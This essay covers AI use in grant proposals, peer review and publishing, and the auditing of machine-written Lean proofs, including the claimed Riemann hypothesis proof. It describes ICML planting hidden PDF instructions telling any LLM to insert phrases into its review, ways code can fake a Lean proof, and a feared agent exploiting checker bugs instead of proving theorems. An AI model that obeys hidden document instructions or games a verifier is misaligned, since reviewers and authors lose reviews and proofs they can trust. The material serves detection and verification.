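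The ERC tried to reduce demand in April 2026 by making unsuccessful applicants wait longer before they could reapply. Its president, Maria Leptin, said panels that used to discuss 50 to 150 proposals in a week-long meeting were facing more than 250. In a 40-hour week, that leaves less than ten minutes per proposal, down from at least 16. Times Higher Education's *If the ERC is the victim of its own success* reports that more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter against the plan, and that the ERC withdrew most of it within a fortnight. The signatories argued that it would penalise good proposals, discourage early-career researchers and fall hardest on poorer institutions and countries. The longer wait now applies only to Synergy Grants, which fund small groups.

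Years before ChatGPT, NSF's biology directorate limited each scientist to one proposal in its core programmes, to stop people from resubmitting rejected proposals with minor changes. Seventy biologists wrote to the director in protest and the agency reversed the policy, according to The Scientist's *NSF Reverses Policy Limiting Grant Proposal Submissions*. Some NSF programmes have limits again in 2026, but Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software, reports that the limits vary widely and that most divisions have none.

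These cases suggest that a cap on applications is seldom both popular and effective. NIH's limit of six has probably lasted because it affects so few people, but for the same reason it saves reviewers little work.

### AI text in proposals and the limits of detectors

The most detailed evidence on applicants' use of AI comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which studied confidential NSF and NIH proposals from two large American universities, including proposals that failed. The researchers estimated the share of sentences in each abstract that an LLM had modified, using the word-frequency method that Liang and colleagues had applied to papers. The share rose sharply from 2023. Grants split into two groups, one with almost no AI text and one with around 10% to 15%. The second group looks more like people editing with AI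 than having it write whole proposals. But the estimates cover only abstracts, and the researchers calibrated their method on GPT-3.5, an old model, so it may miss text from newer ones.

Qian and colleagues compared proposals by the same investigator. At NIH, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher. They found no such association at NSF. The study can't show that AI caused the difference, since investigators may use AI more on projects that were already likely to win. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) covers far more grants, with 221,425 abstracts from NSF, NIH and UKRI, but all of them won funding, so they can't show whether AI helps applicants win. Still, the NIH result could give applicants a reason to use AI despite the ban.

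NIH says it will keep using the latest technology to detect AI-generated text, but its notice gives no error rate. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the applications that people wrote themselves, it would flag 100 of every 10,000 such applications.

NIH's rule also covers individual sections, which makes false flags more likely. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest sections, checks ten sections separately, and makes independent errors, the chance that an honest application gets at least one flag is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

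| False-positive rate (assumed) | Honest applications flagged out of 10,000, one check each | With ten sections checked separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | about 100 |
| 1% | 100 | about 956 |
| 5% | 500 | about 4,013 |

In practice the errors would be correlated, because a writing style that triggers the detector in one section will often trigger it in the next. The real number would therefore lie between the two columns.

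How reliable a flag is also depends on how many applications AI actually wrote. Suppose there are 500 AI-written applications alongside the 10,000 honest ones, and the detector catches 80% of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, with one check per application, it flags 400 correctly and 100 wrongly, so one accusation in five is false. If there are only 50 AI-written applications, it flags 40 correctly and still flags 100 wrongly. About 70% of the accusations are then false, and a funder that rejected every flagged application would be punishing mostly honest people.

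Non-native writers of English could be falsely accused most often. Many of them use AI to correct their language, which UKRI and Wellcome consider too minor to declare, but a detector may be unable to tell corrected text from AI-written content. Qian and colleagues, for instance, calibrated their detector on abstracts that people wrote and GPT-3.5 then reworded, so it responds to wording regardless of who had the idea. Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 honest applicants write in a style that the detector wrongly flags 5% of the time, and the rate for the other 7,000 is 1%. It would flag 150 of the first group and 70 of the second, so the first group would make up 30% of honest applicants but 68% of those falsely accused.

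A funder can reply that a flag need only start an inquiry, in which the applicant could produce drafts or explain the project. That removes much of the unfairness, but it takes staff time, and honest applicants would still have to defend themselves. A funder can also dispute the complaint that the ban is unenforceable, because even if detectors fail, a signed certification gives it grounds to act when other evidence turns up, such as fabricated references. This is a fair reply for blatant cases, but the certification won't deter a careful applicant who checks the references.

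The more basic objection is that these rules concern text, when what matters is the quality of the ideas. Qian and colleagues found some support for this objection. They measured how much each abstract differed in meaning from the projects that the same agency had funded in the previous year. Awards with high AI use ranked lower on this measure than awards with low use, by about five percentile points at NSF and about four at NIH. To test whether AI had merely made the wording more uniform, the researchers had an LLM rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewritten versions were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals, so the difference probably lies in what people propose, which a text detector would not address.

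### Reducing the load without detecting AI

Funders can instead change how they select applications, so that who wrote the text matters less. In a partial lottery, reviewers identify the clearly excellent and clearly weak applications, and the funder draws the remaining winners at random from the middle. Reviewers then spend no time ranking applications they can barely tell apart, and applicants gain less from polishing their prose. NIH's panels already vote on which applications belong in a middle third that stays eligible for funding without discussion, so a lottery there would take little extra work.

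A lottery without a cap on applications per person would reward people for submitting more. If each application in the middle group has a 10% chance, a researcher with six applications there has a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of winning at least one grant, and a researcher with 40 has a chance of over 98%. A funder that adopts a lottery should therefore also set a cap.

Another possibility is distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. UKRI is expanding its use from October 2026 after what it calls promising trials by two of its research councils. The number of reviewers grows with the number of applications, as it does at the ICLR conference, which requires authors to review. If applicants must review eight proposals for each one they submit, someone who submits 40 must review 320, which would deter most people. But applicants may mark down their rivals, more people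 see unpublished ideas, and someone who used AI to write 40 applications might use it to write the 320 reviews. A funder can reduce the first problem by assigning applicants only proposals they are not competing against.

UKRI is also adopting measures that cut the number of full reviews. It will work with universities to limit applications where it expects high volumes. This saves UKRI time but shifts some of the selection to universities. Its staff will test rejecting weak applications before any expert sees them. It will interview applicants for riskier awards, and it already forbids them to use AI in interviews. Interviews directly test whether applicants understand their proposals, which no text detector can do, but they take a lot of time. Half an hour with each of the ERC's 7,710 Starting Grant applicants would take 3,855 hours, while interviewing only the best 750 would take 375.

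Finally, UKRI will test AI as an assessor. It will work with the UK Metascience Unit, a government-backed group that studies how to fund research, to compare an AI's assessments of past applications with the decisions UKRI made. Agreement would show that AI can imitate the panels, but not that the panels chose well. An AI that had learned to imitate past decisions might also favour proposals that resemble recently funded work, the kind that Qian and colleagues associate with heavy AI use.

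## Setting rules for publishing AI-produced findings

Journals, conferences and preprint servers receive finished work, so they can demand evidence with it, unlike funders, who must decide before there is any result. They can require authors to name a person who will answer for the result, state which AI tools and prompts they used, and share the data, the code and logs of what the AI did. They can also limit how much each person submits. Most venues began by requiring the named person and the statement about AI use, which are easy for authors to provide but do little to help others check the result.

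### What the main rules require

Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, report that some researchers listed ChatGPT as a co-author in 2022 and 2023. Publishers including Nature, Science and Elsevier responded by barring AI systems from authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, explained in 2023 that a chatbot cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, took the same position that year in *Authorship and AI tools*.

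These rules mainly settle who gets credit and blame. They help with checking only by giving readers who doubt a result someone to ask, and that person may not know the answer. Chesterman and Loy cite a peer-reviewed materials science article that opened with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". The article had human authors, but apparently neither they nor the reviewers had read its first sentence carefully.

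The same bodies also ask authors to disclose their use of AI, in varying detail. Science requires the most detail. It banned AI-generated text in January 2023, then replaced the ban that November with a requirement to report the tool, its version and the full prompt. ICLR set a stricter penalty, saying that for 2026 it would reject papers without review if their authors had used LLMs extensively and not disclosed it.

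| Body | What authors must say about AI | Data and code |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE (2023) | How they used it, in the cover letter and the paper | Data-sharing statement for clinical trials |
| COPE (2023) | Which tool they used and how | Left to each journal |
| Nature | LLM use, in the methods; copy-editing is exempt | Statement on where the data are; reviewers can ask for code that is central to the claims |
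| Science (from November 2023) | Tool, version and full prompt | Must be available on publication |
| arXiv | Significant use, as part of the methods | No requirement |
| ICLR (2026) | Any use of an LLM | Encouraged |

The data and code requirements help people check findings more than the AI rules do, because they let someone rerun an analysis whether a person or an AI wrote it. These requirements mostly predate ChatGPT and have nothing to do with AI.

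### How many authors comply

Most leading journals quickly adopted a policy on AI. Ganjavi, Eppler and colleagues (2024), in *Publishers' and journals' instructions to authors on use of generative artificial intelligence*, found guidance at 87 of 100 highly ranked journals, but at only 24 of the 100 largest publishers.

Few authors seem to follow these policies. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, examined 5,114 journals, 70% of which had an AI policy. AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. He and Bu also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 (0.1%) that disclosed using AI. If AI had modified the text of just one paper in ten, about 1% of those papers disclosed it. The search may have missed some disclosures, and some of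 the undisclosed use was probably copy-editing that journals exempt, but neither seems likely to explain a gap this large.

The American Association for Cancer Research asks authors about AI use when they submit. Nature reported in 2025 that the association ran a detector over its 2024 submissions and found probable AI text in 23% of abstracts, while fewer than a quarter of the authors who had used AI disclosed it. That disclosure rate is still poor, but it suggests that a question on the submission form works better than a sentence in the instructions to authors. Norms may also be changing, at least in mathematics, where a quarter of preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026.

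Authors have little reason to disclose AI use if readers think less of papers that used it and nobody penalizes authors for failing to disclose. ICLR's rule changes this by allowing extensive use if authors disclose it and making undisclosed extensive use grounds for rejection. But the rule depends on detecting AI text, which poses the same problems here as it does for funders.

### arXiv's steps since October 2025

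arXiv does not peer review papers. Its volunteer moderators check that a submission is in scope and meets basic scholarly standards, so its rules mostly protect their time. The computer science section's rule of October 2025 passed some of the work to journals and conferences, which must now accept survey articles first and, according to *Attention Authors* (2025), position papers too.

In January 2026 arXiv began requiring first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Before that, an academic email address was enough to start submitting. In mathematics, *Math Endorsement* allows automatic endorsement only for people who have an institutional address and have claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted. These rules make it harder to post papers through a stream of new accounts, but they also make it harder for honest newcomers who don't know anyone in the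 field to submit their work. They also don't test whether a paper is right.

Since February, arXiv has required every paper to be in English or come with a full translation, partly because moderators can't judge papers in languages they don't read. Physics Today (2026) reports more than 45 comments opposing the change, which arXiv's administrators called record pushback.

In May, Thomas Dietterich, who chaired the computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an LLM had written. 404 Media quotes his examples, which include invented references and a chatbot's note telling the authors to fill in the real numbers from their experiments. According to The Next Web, a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal.

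Dietterich said that after the ban, an author's submissions would have to pass peer review first. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026) in July. He said arXiv imposes this condition in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts it after three peer-reviewed papers.

This measure does more than any of arXiv's others to encourage checking, because it punishes authors for failing to check rather than for using AI. arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible, which gives each of them a reason to read the paper. Holding everyone responsible can't work for a collaboration of thousands, so arXiv would let such a collaboration identify and sanction whoever posted the paper without clearance. It also doesn't work when someone adds a researcher's name without asking, which arXiv treats as major misconduct.

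Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Checking for invented references, at least, looks manageable. An audit found one per 277 papers in PubMed in early 2026. At that rate, arXiv's 40,363 submissions in September 2026 would have contained about 146. Software can find most of these by looking up each reference, leaving staff a few cases a day to confirm.

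A bigger problem is that authors can run the same software. Someone who deletes the false references and the chatbot's remarks can leave a wrong analysis untouched, and the paper will look more careful than it is. Sigurðsson says detection tools have a short useful life because AI changes and users react to what arXiv does. The ban will therefore probably catch careless authors at first and fewer people over time, and have little effect on the errors that matter most.

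On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Monthly submissions doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then doubled again in only two years. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, about 22 for every 100 papers.

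Dietterich told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors was sending many low-quality papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks. A limit per person suits that problem. According to The Insider, rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators have to read them too, but a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it. An astronomy blogger, telescoper (2026), expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns. One person can upload 24 papers a year, four times the number of applications NIH allows, and five co-authors could upload 120. Counting each paper against every author would prevent this, but it would also block senior scientists who legitimately sign many papers from large groups.

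Avasthi (2026) objects to the limit in principle, arguing that it ties the amount of science entering the record to the time volunteers have, even though AI and automated laboratories let people answer in days questions that used to take months. The objection has some merit, because the limit treats a careful laboratory with ten real results like a paper mill. But a laboratory can put several results in one paper, and arXiv complains that many authors are instead splitting their work across several. Authors can also post elsewhere, as OpenAI did with its 722 manuscripts. A higher limit for people whose earlier papers have held up would address much of Avasthi's complaint, though someone would have to track which papers had held up.

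### How a conference punished reviewers for using AI

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) enforced an AI rule on a large scale in 2026, against reviewers rather than authors. Reviewers worked under either Policy A, which banned LLMs, or Policy B, which allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could insist on Policy A for their own papers only if they were willing to follow it when they reviewed. Reviewers who strongly preferred Policy B did not have to work under Policy A.

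*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) describes how the organisers caught violations. They hid an instruction in each submission's PDF, invisible to a human reader, for any LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to write the right pair by chance. A person then inspected every flagged review. The organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. The method does not rely on writing style, so it avoids ordinary detectors' risk of wrongly flagging non-native writers.

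The organisers found that 506 reviewers had written 795 reviews that broke Policy A, about 1% of all reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers reviewed, and ICML rejected the 497 submissions tied to them, about 2% of all submissions. It deleted the reviews that broke the policy. It also removed 51 reviewers who had used LLMs in more than half of their reviews, and deleted all the reviews they had written.

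The hidden instruction almost certainly missed some violations. It was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and it catches only people who give the PDF to a model and copy the answer. Even then, some models ignore it, although in tests most followed it more than 80% of the time.

ICML could impose such a heavy penalty because its reviewers had papers of their own at stake. It requires authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for every submission, and anyone who submits four or more papers must help run the review process. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warned that reviewers who broke the rule could lose all their own submissions. A journal whose reviewers have no paper under consideration can do little more than stop inviting them.

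Enforcement also used up some of the reviewing effort it was meant to protect. Area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, might have to find new reviewers, and reviewers who lost their own papers might stop responding. The rejections had nothing to do with the papers' merit and also penalized co-authors who had broken no rule. But authors who asked for a human review had good reason to expect one, and people soon stop following a rule that nobody enforces.

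Agarwal and colleagues say they do not judge the quality of the flagged reviews. ICML's *LLM Policy* describes a built-in experiment that randomly assigns some reviewers to a policy and compares the outcomes. If reviews under Policy A, which bans AI, turn out no better, the case for the ban would have to rest on confidentiality, authors' consent and the value of keeping people in practice.

### Venues that invited AI authors

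A few venues have invited AI-written papers to see how good they are. James Zou of Stanford University and colleagues held one such online conference, Agents4Science, in October 2025. An AI system had to be the main author of each paper, and authors had to state how much people and AI each contributed to the hypothesis, design, analysis and writing. AI systems reviewed the submissions, and human experts assessed the highest-ranked papers. The organisers accepted 48 of more than 300 submissions. Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who judged some of the papers, said those she read were technically correct but neither interesting nor important.

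In 2025, the company Sakana AI submitted three entirely AI-written papers to a workshop at the ICLR conference, with the organisers' agreement. The workshop's ordinary reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed. The company later said that its system had sometimes made embarrassing citation errors, such as crediting a standard type of neural network to the wrong source.

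Both trials involved few papers and used models that are now well out of date, and newer ones would probably do better on technical quality. The trials are still a useful example of labelling, since everyone who read an Agents4Science paper knew what had produced it, and the detailed statements of who did what go well beyond what journals ask for. But a separate venue can't keep AI-written papers out of other venues. Researchers who want credit towards promotion have a strong incentive to send such papers to an ordinary journal without disclosing how they were written.

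### What has to accompany disclosure

If a paper names the model that analysed its data and prints the full prompt, readers know where errors may have come from, but not whether there are any. Running the prompt again may not help, because a model can answer differently each time and companies retire old versions. Avasthi's criticism of arXiv opens with a disclosure that she had Claude, an AI model, organise her complaints into a blog post, which she then revised. Such disclosure is good practice, but readers still have to judge the argument for themselves.

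Data and code are much more useful than the prompt for checking a finding. If an AI system writes code that analyses a dataset, anyone with the code and the dataset can rerun the analysis without the AI. When the model produces the data, for example by classifying 10,000 medical notes, authors also need to save its individual answers so that a checker can compare a random sample with the original notes.

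Even a result that anyone can reproduce may be the best of many attempts. Suppose an AI agent tries 20 independent analyses of data that contain no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If researchers publish only that one, with its code and data, anyone who reruns it will get the reported result. A log of all 20 attempts would expose the problem. Registered reports address it by fixing the analysis in advance.

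*Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Eren and Perez, 2025) proposes a disclosure standard for AI use. Authors would list the models and versions, prompts, datasets and sources they used, and the points at which a person made a decision. They would link to a record of the agent's work, including its settings. An "AI Contributions" section would name the person who supervised each task. Reviewers and editors would also disclose their use of AI, and could not leave the final decision to it.

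Reviewers who have to read full logs are worse off than before, because an agent can produce thousands of pages with no effort from the author. A venue could ask for a one-page summary stating how many runs and analyses there were and how the authors chose among them, then check a random sample of the summaries against the full logs. Authors could also delete the failed runs and submit only the log of the one that worked. That would be harder if the AI provider or a university server stored the logs as the agent worked, but few venues could insist on this today, and research with patient data or trade secrets would need exceptions.

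A venue could ask the named authors to list which claims they checked themselves and how, so that reviewers know where to look first. When a paper is close to acceptance, an editor could spend 20 minutes on a call asking its authors to explain a step or two. For 500 papers a year, this would take about 167 hours, which a large journal could manage. The call would be a fairly good test of whether anyone understands the work, though it would become less reliable if authors started reading out answers from a chatbot.

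A venue that can add only one requirement should probably ask for data and working code. Software can then check at submission whether the code reproduces the reported numbers from the data, and return the paper if it doesn't, before any reviewer spends time on it. This test does not suit every field; mathematical proofs, for example, need their own standards.

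## Checking a machine-made proof without reading it

If authors write a proof in Lean, a journal can rerun it before any reviewer sees it, just as it can rerun an analysis from code and data. Mathematicians wanted this kind of check long before AI could write proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson claimed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, the twelve referees at the Annals of Mathematics would say only that they were 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then organised a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years and was finished in 2014.

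AI has made formal proofs far easier to write. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Nobody will read all of that, so people need another way to check whether such a proof is sound.

### How a proof assistant works

Lean treats a proof as a piece of code that has to fit a statement. Here is a very small example, adapted from the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*:

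```
theorem swap_pair (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun ⟨a, b⟩ => ⟨b, a⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, for any propositions A and B, if "A and B" holds, then "B and A" holds. The second line is the proof, which Lean users call a proof term. In Lean, a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A (here the small a) and a proof of B (here the small b). The proof term is a function that takes such a pair and returns its parts in the opposite order, which gives a proof of "B and A".

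The kernel checks that every part of the term has the right type. The first place in the new pair requires a proof of B, and b is one. If the author had forgotten to swap the parts and written ⟨a, b⟩ on the right, the first place would hold a proof of A, and the kernel would reject the term. A long proof requires millions of these checks, all equally mechanical.

People and AI systems seldom write such terms by hand. They write commands for Lean to search for a proof or simplify an expression, and a large part of Lean called the elaborator turns these into terms. The elaborator is complicated and has bugs, but they can't make a false theorem pass if the kernel checks the resulting term. Subramanian (2026) argues in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that this division suits AI-assisted mathematics because the kernel's check does not depend on who or what produced the term.

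A proof may rely on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The swap example needs none. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three: that two propositions are equal if each implies the other, that one can choose an element from any nonempty collection, and that related objects become equal when grouped into classes. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates a system close to Lean's into ordinary set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. Mathematicians who accept set theory therefore have little more to accept.

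Most Lean proofs also build on Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors.

### The audit, step by step

Lean can compile code without an error even if the code doesn't prove the theorem its author claims. In his blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains how to check for this. He asks whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Answering these questions takes five checks in practice.

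An auditor begins by compiling the published source code from scratch, on a machine the author doesn't control. This exposes missing files and steps that Lean cannot complete, which is enough to reject many bad proofs. Rute (2025) says in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, that proofs by cranks and AI often don't compile. The auditor should use a sandbox, an environment cut off from the network and from other files, because Lean code can run programs while it compiles and could in theory delete the auditor's files.

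Compiling a very large proof also takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. It would be awkward for a journal to have to borrow the author's computer, so publishers or universities would need to provide machines of this size.

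Code can tamper with Lean and still compile. In 2023 Jannis Limperg used Lean's programming features to produce an apparent proof of False, a proposition from which every statement follows. Lean also has a debugging option that turns off the kernel's check. Niels Voss lists both in the discussion that Rute opened. To catch such tricks, the auditor replays the compiled files, sending every definition and proof term through the kernel again without running any of the author's commands. But a replay uses the same kernel, so it can't detect a bug in the kernel.

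The auditor exports the proof as an inert data file and runs it through checkers that other people have written, often in other programming languages. One of these, nanoda, is written in Rust. Mario Carneiro was still developing another, lean4lean, when he found a bug in Lean's kernel in May 2025. The kernel's developers have since fixed the bug.

Bugs of this kind used to be rare. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, in Lean's kernel as well as in the other checkers. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone told it to, but he took the risk seriously enough to write con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness.

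Using several proof checkers, like using several AI reviewers, helps less if they all miss the same errors. Separate programmers are unlikely to make the same coding mistake, but their checkers all apply the same rules. If Lean's logic were inconsistent, every checker could follow those rules correctly and still accept a false theorem. A checker that has been proved never to accept a false theorem guards against this too, provided that set theory is consistent, but its users still have to trust the compiler and the computer that run it.

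The auditor also lists the axioms that the theorem depends on, which reveals extra assumptions and placeholders. An author can write "sorry" where a proof is missing, and Lean will accept the theorem but normally print a warning. In April 2025 Wang Jingting noticed that some proofs in a paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system for writing Lean proofs, were not proofs. A bug in an old version of Lean had let a failed search command fill the gap with a placeholder without printing a warning. The list of axioms would have shown the placeholder. The list can be wrong if the code has tampered with Lean, as Limperg's did, so it is reliable only together with a replay or an outside checker.

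### Whether the code states the right theorem

A proof of the wrong theorem could pass all these checks. Comparator, a tool from the non-profit Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), handles the part of this problem that can be checked mechanically. Someone the auditor trusts writes a short "challenge file" that contains only the statement, with the proof left blank. Comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly this statement. This catches code that quietly redefines a term in the statement, such as addition. It can't check whether the challenge file expresses what mathematicians mean by the theorem.

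A person has to judge that, and mistakes are easy to make. Buzzard's example on Xena looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, is false in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Someone would probably notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that make a theorem true but too easy to prove are more dangerous. If a theorem assumes that a number x is both greater than 5 and less than 3, no number meets both conditions, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about x. The list of axioms doesn't show the problem, because the impossible conditions are part of the theorem.

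The statement proved in Lean often differs from what readers expect. Buzzard counts around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about one in eight, where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main result. Translators who mean to state the main result also get it wrong, as with the 11 faulty translations among 50 theorems from the Annals of Mathematics.

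The amount someone must read to check a statement varies enormously. An expert can check a statement about whole numbers in a minute. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code because Mathlib does not yet contain the necessary definitions. The company Axiom announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement it proves depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries in the catalogue.

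Buzzard says the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that its code proves it. The proof is good evidence that no definition leaves out a real group, since the catalogue would then be incomplete and the theorem false. But it wouldn't reveal a definition loose enough to let in groups that don't belong, because that would make the theorem easier to prove. People therefore still need to read the definitions.

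A journal could require authors to supply a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, and to name a person outside the project who has compared the file with the theorem in the paper. The comparison is easiest for famous conjectures, whose statements many people have examined. Timothy Chow points out in the same forum discussion that an average referee would find it much harder to confirm that a Lean theorem matches a technical lemma in a preprint. Most papers contain many such lemmas, so a journal may have to limit the requirement to the main results.

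### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that the function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is 1/2.

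Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no conventional paper. According to Maier (2026), *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the code has 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. It ends in five theorems, which are the Riemann hypothesis and four extensions of it to Dirichlet L-functions, which govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

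The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. The statement, which the Lean FRO endorsed, works through Buzzard's four questions. He had published them eight days before the release, so nobody had tailored them to this proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept the most detailed public record of the checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). He reports that by the evening of the first day, all the code had compiled without errors and Lean's kernel had accepted a replay of every module. The checker nanoda accepted the full exported proof in less than 28 minutes. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which ruled out a doctored copy of Mathlib that replaced the Riemann hypothesis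 with an easier statement.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, started again from the published archive on computers at the University of Waterloo. He compiled it, listed the axioms, replayed it through the kernel and ran the checker nanoda, which checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the five theorems depend on. He found no errors. He also scanned the source for unproved assumptions and explained why each of the five formal statements means what it should. That explanation goes beyond the joint statement, which certifies only the Riemann hypothesis.

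On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length.

| Check | Original proof | Shorter proof, compact edition |
|---|---|---|
| Compile from source | All 175,187 modules; a rebuild in a sandbox gave an identical export | All 794 modules |
| Replay through Lean's kernel | Every module accepted | Every module accepted |
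| Independent checkers | Accepted by nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron | Accepted by the same four |
| Axioms | Lean's three standard ones | Lean's three standard ones |
| Comparison with the trusted statement | Matched in two separate tools | Matched |
| Lean's kernels on the full export | No verdict by the morning of 22 November | Accepted on 26 November |

The last row shows a small discrepancy. In their joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. Maier reports that the kernel's runs on the full export were still going the next morning. The kernel had by then accepted every module separately, so the statement was at most slightly premature. The discrepancy matters less because the shorter proof establishes the same theorems, and Comparator's full run accepted it with all six kernels. Rubinstein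 made that run without Comparator's sandbox, which his cluster doesn't allow, but Sutherland's runs inside the sandbox gave the same result.

Press accounts also disagree about which checkers come with a proof of their own soundness. ENTER.CO lists nanoda and con-leche, but the joint statement lists con-leche and con-ron. The difference matters because nanoda protects only against mistakes in Lean's kernel, while a checker with a soundness proof also protects against a flaw in Lean's logic.

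The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to check. Mathlib's version fits on one line, and Alpöge did not write it. Loeffler and Stoll had described it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). They had also used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes, which would have been hard to do if the definitions were badly wrong. An AI-generated theorem about objects that Mathlib does not yet define would have none of these advantages.

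Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool based on the model that helped write the proof, so they might have been misled if the tool had misreported a result. But the verdicts come from the checkers rather than from Claude. Rubinstein also published his scripts, and according to the joint statement, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. The use of Claude Code is a reason to have some people run the checks without Claude, but only a slight reason to doubt the proof.

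Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. The checks also depend on Mathlib's one-line statement meaning what number theorists think it means, but many people have read that line. The checkers that read the exported proof all rely on the program that exported it, but Sutherland reduced this dependence by having lean4lean check the compiled modules. An error in the proof is therefore extremely unlikely. This does not settle whether a proof that nobody has read should be enough for mathematicians, or for the problem's million-dollar prize.

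According to the same article, Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival 900-page proof without AI. He had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and they were still working through it afterwards. With the Lean proof, outsiders had nearly all the evidence they needed within two days.

### What other sciences can use

Most sciences can't prove their main claims, but many of their calculations can come with a certificate, a piece of evidence that makes an answer easy to check even if it was hard to find. Someone who claims that 8,051 is not a prime number can supply the factors 83 and 97, and anyone can multiply them to check. The checker does not need to know how the factors were found or trust the program that found them.

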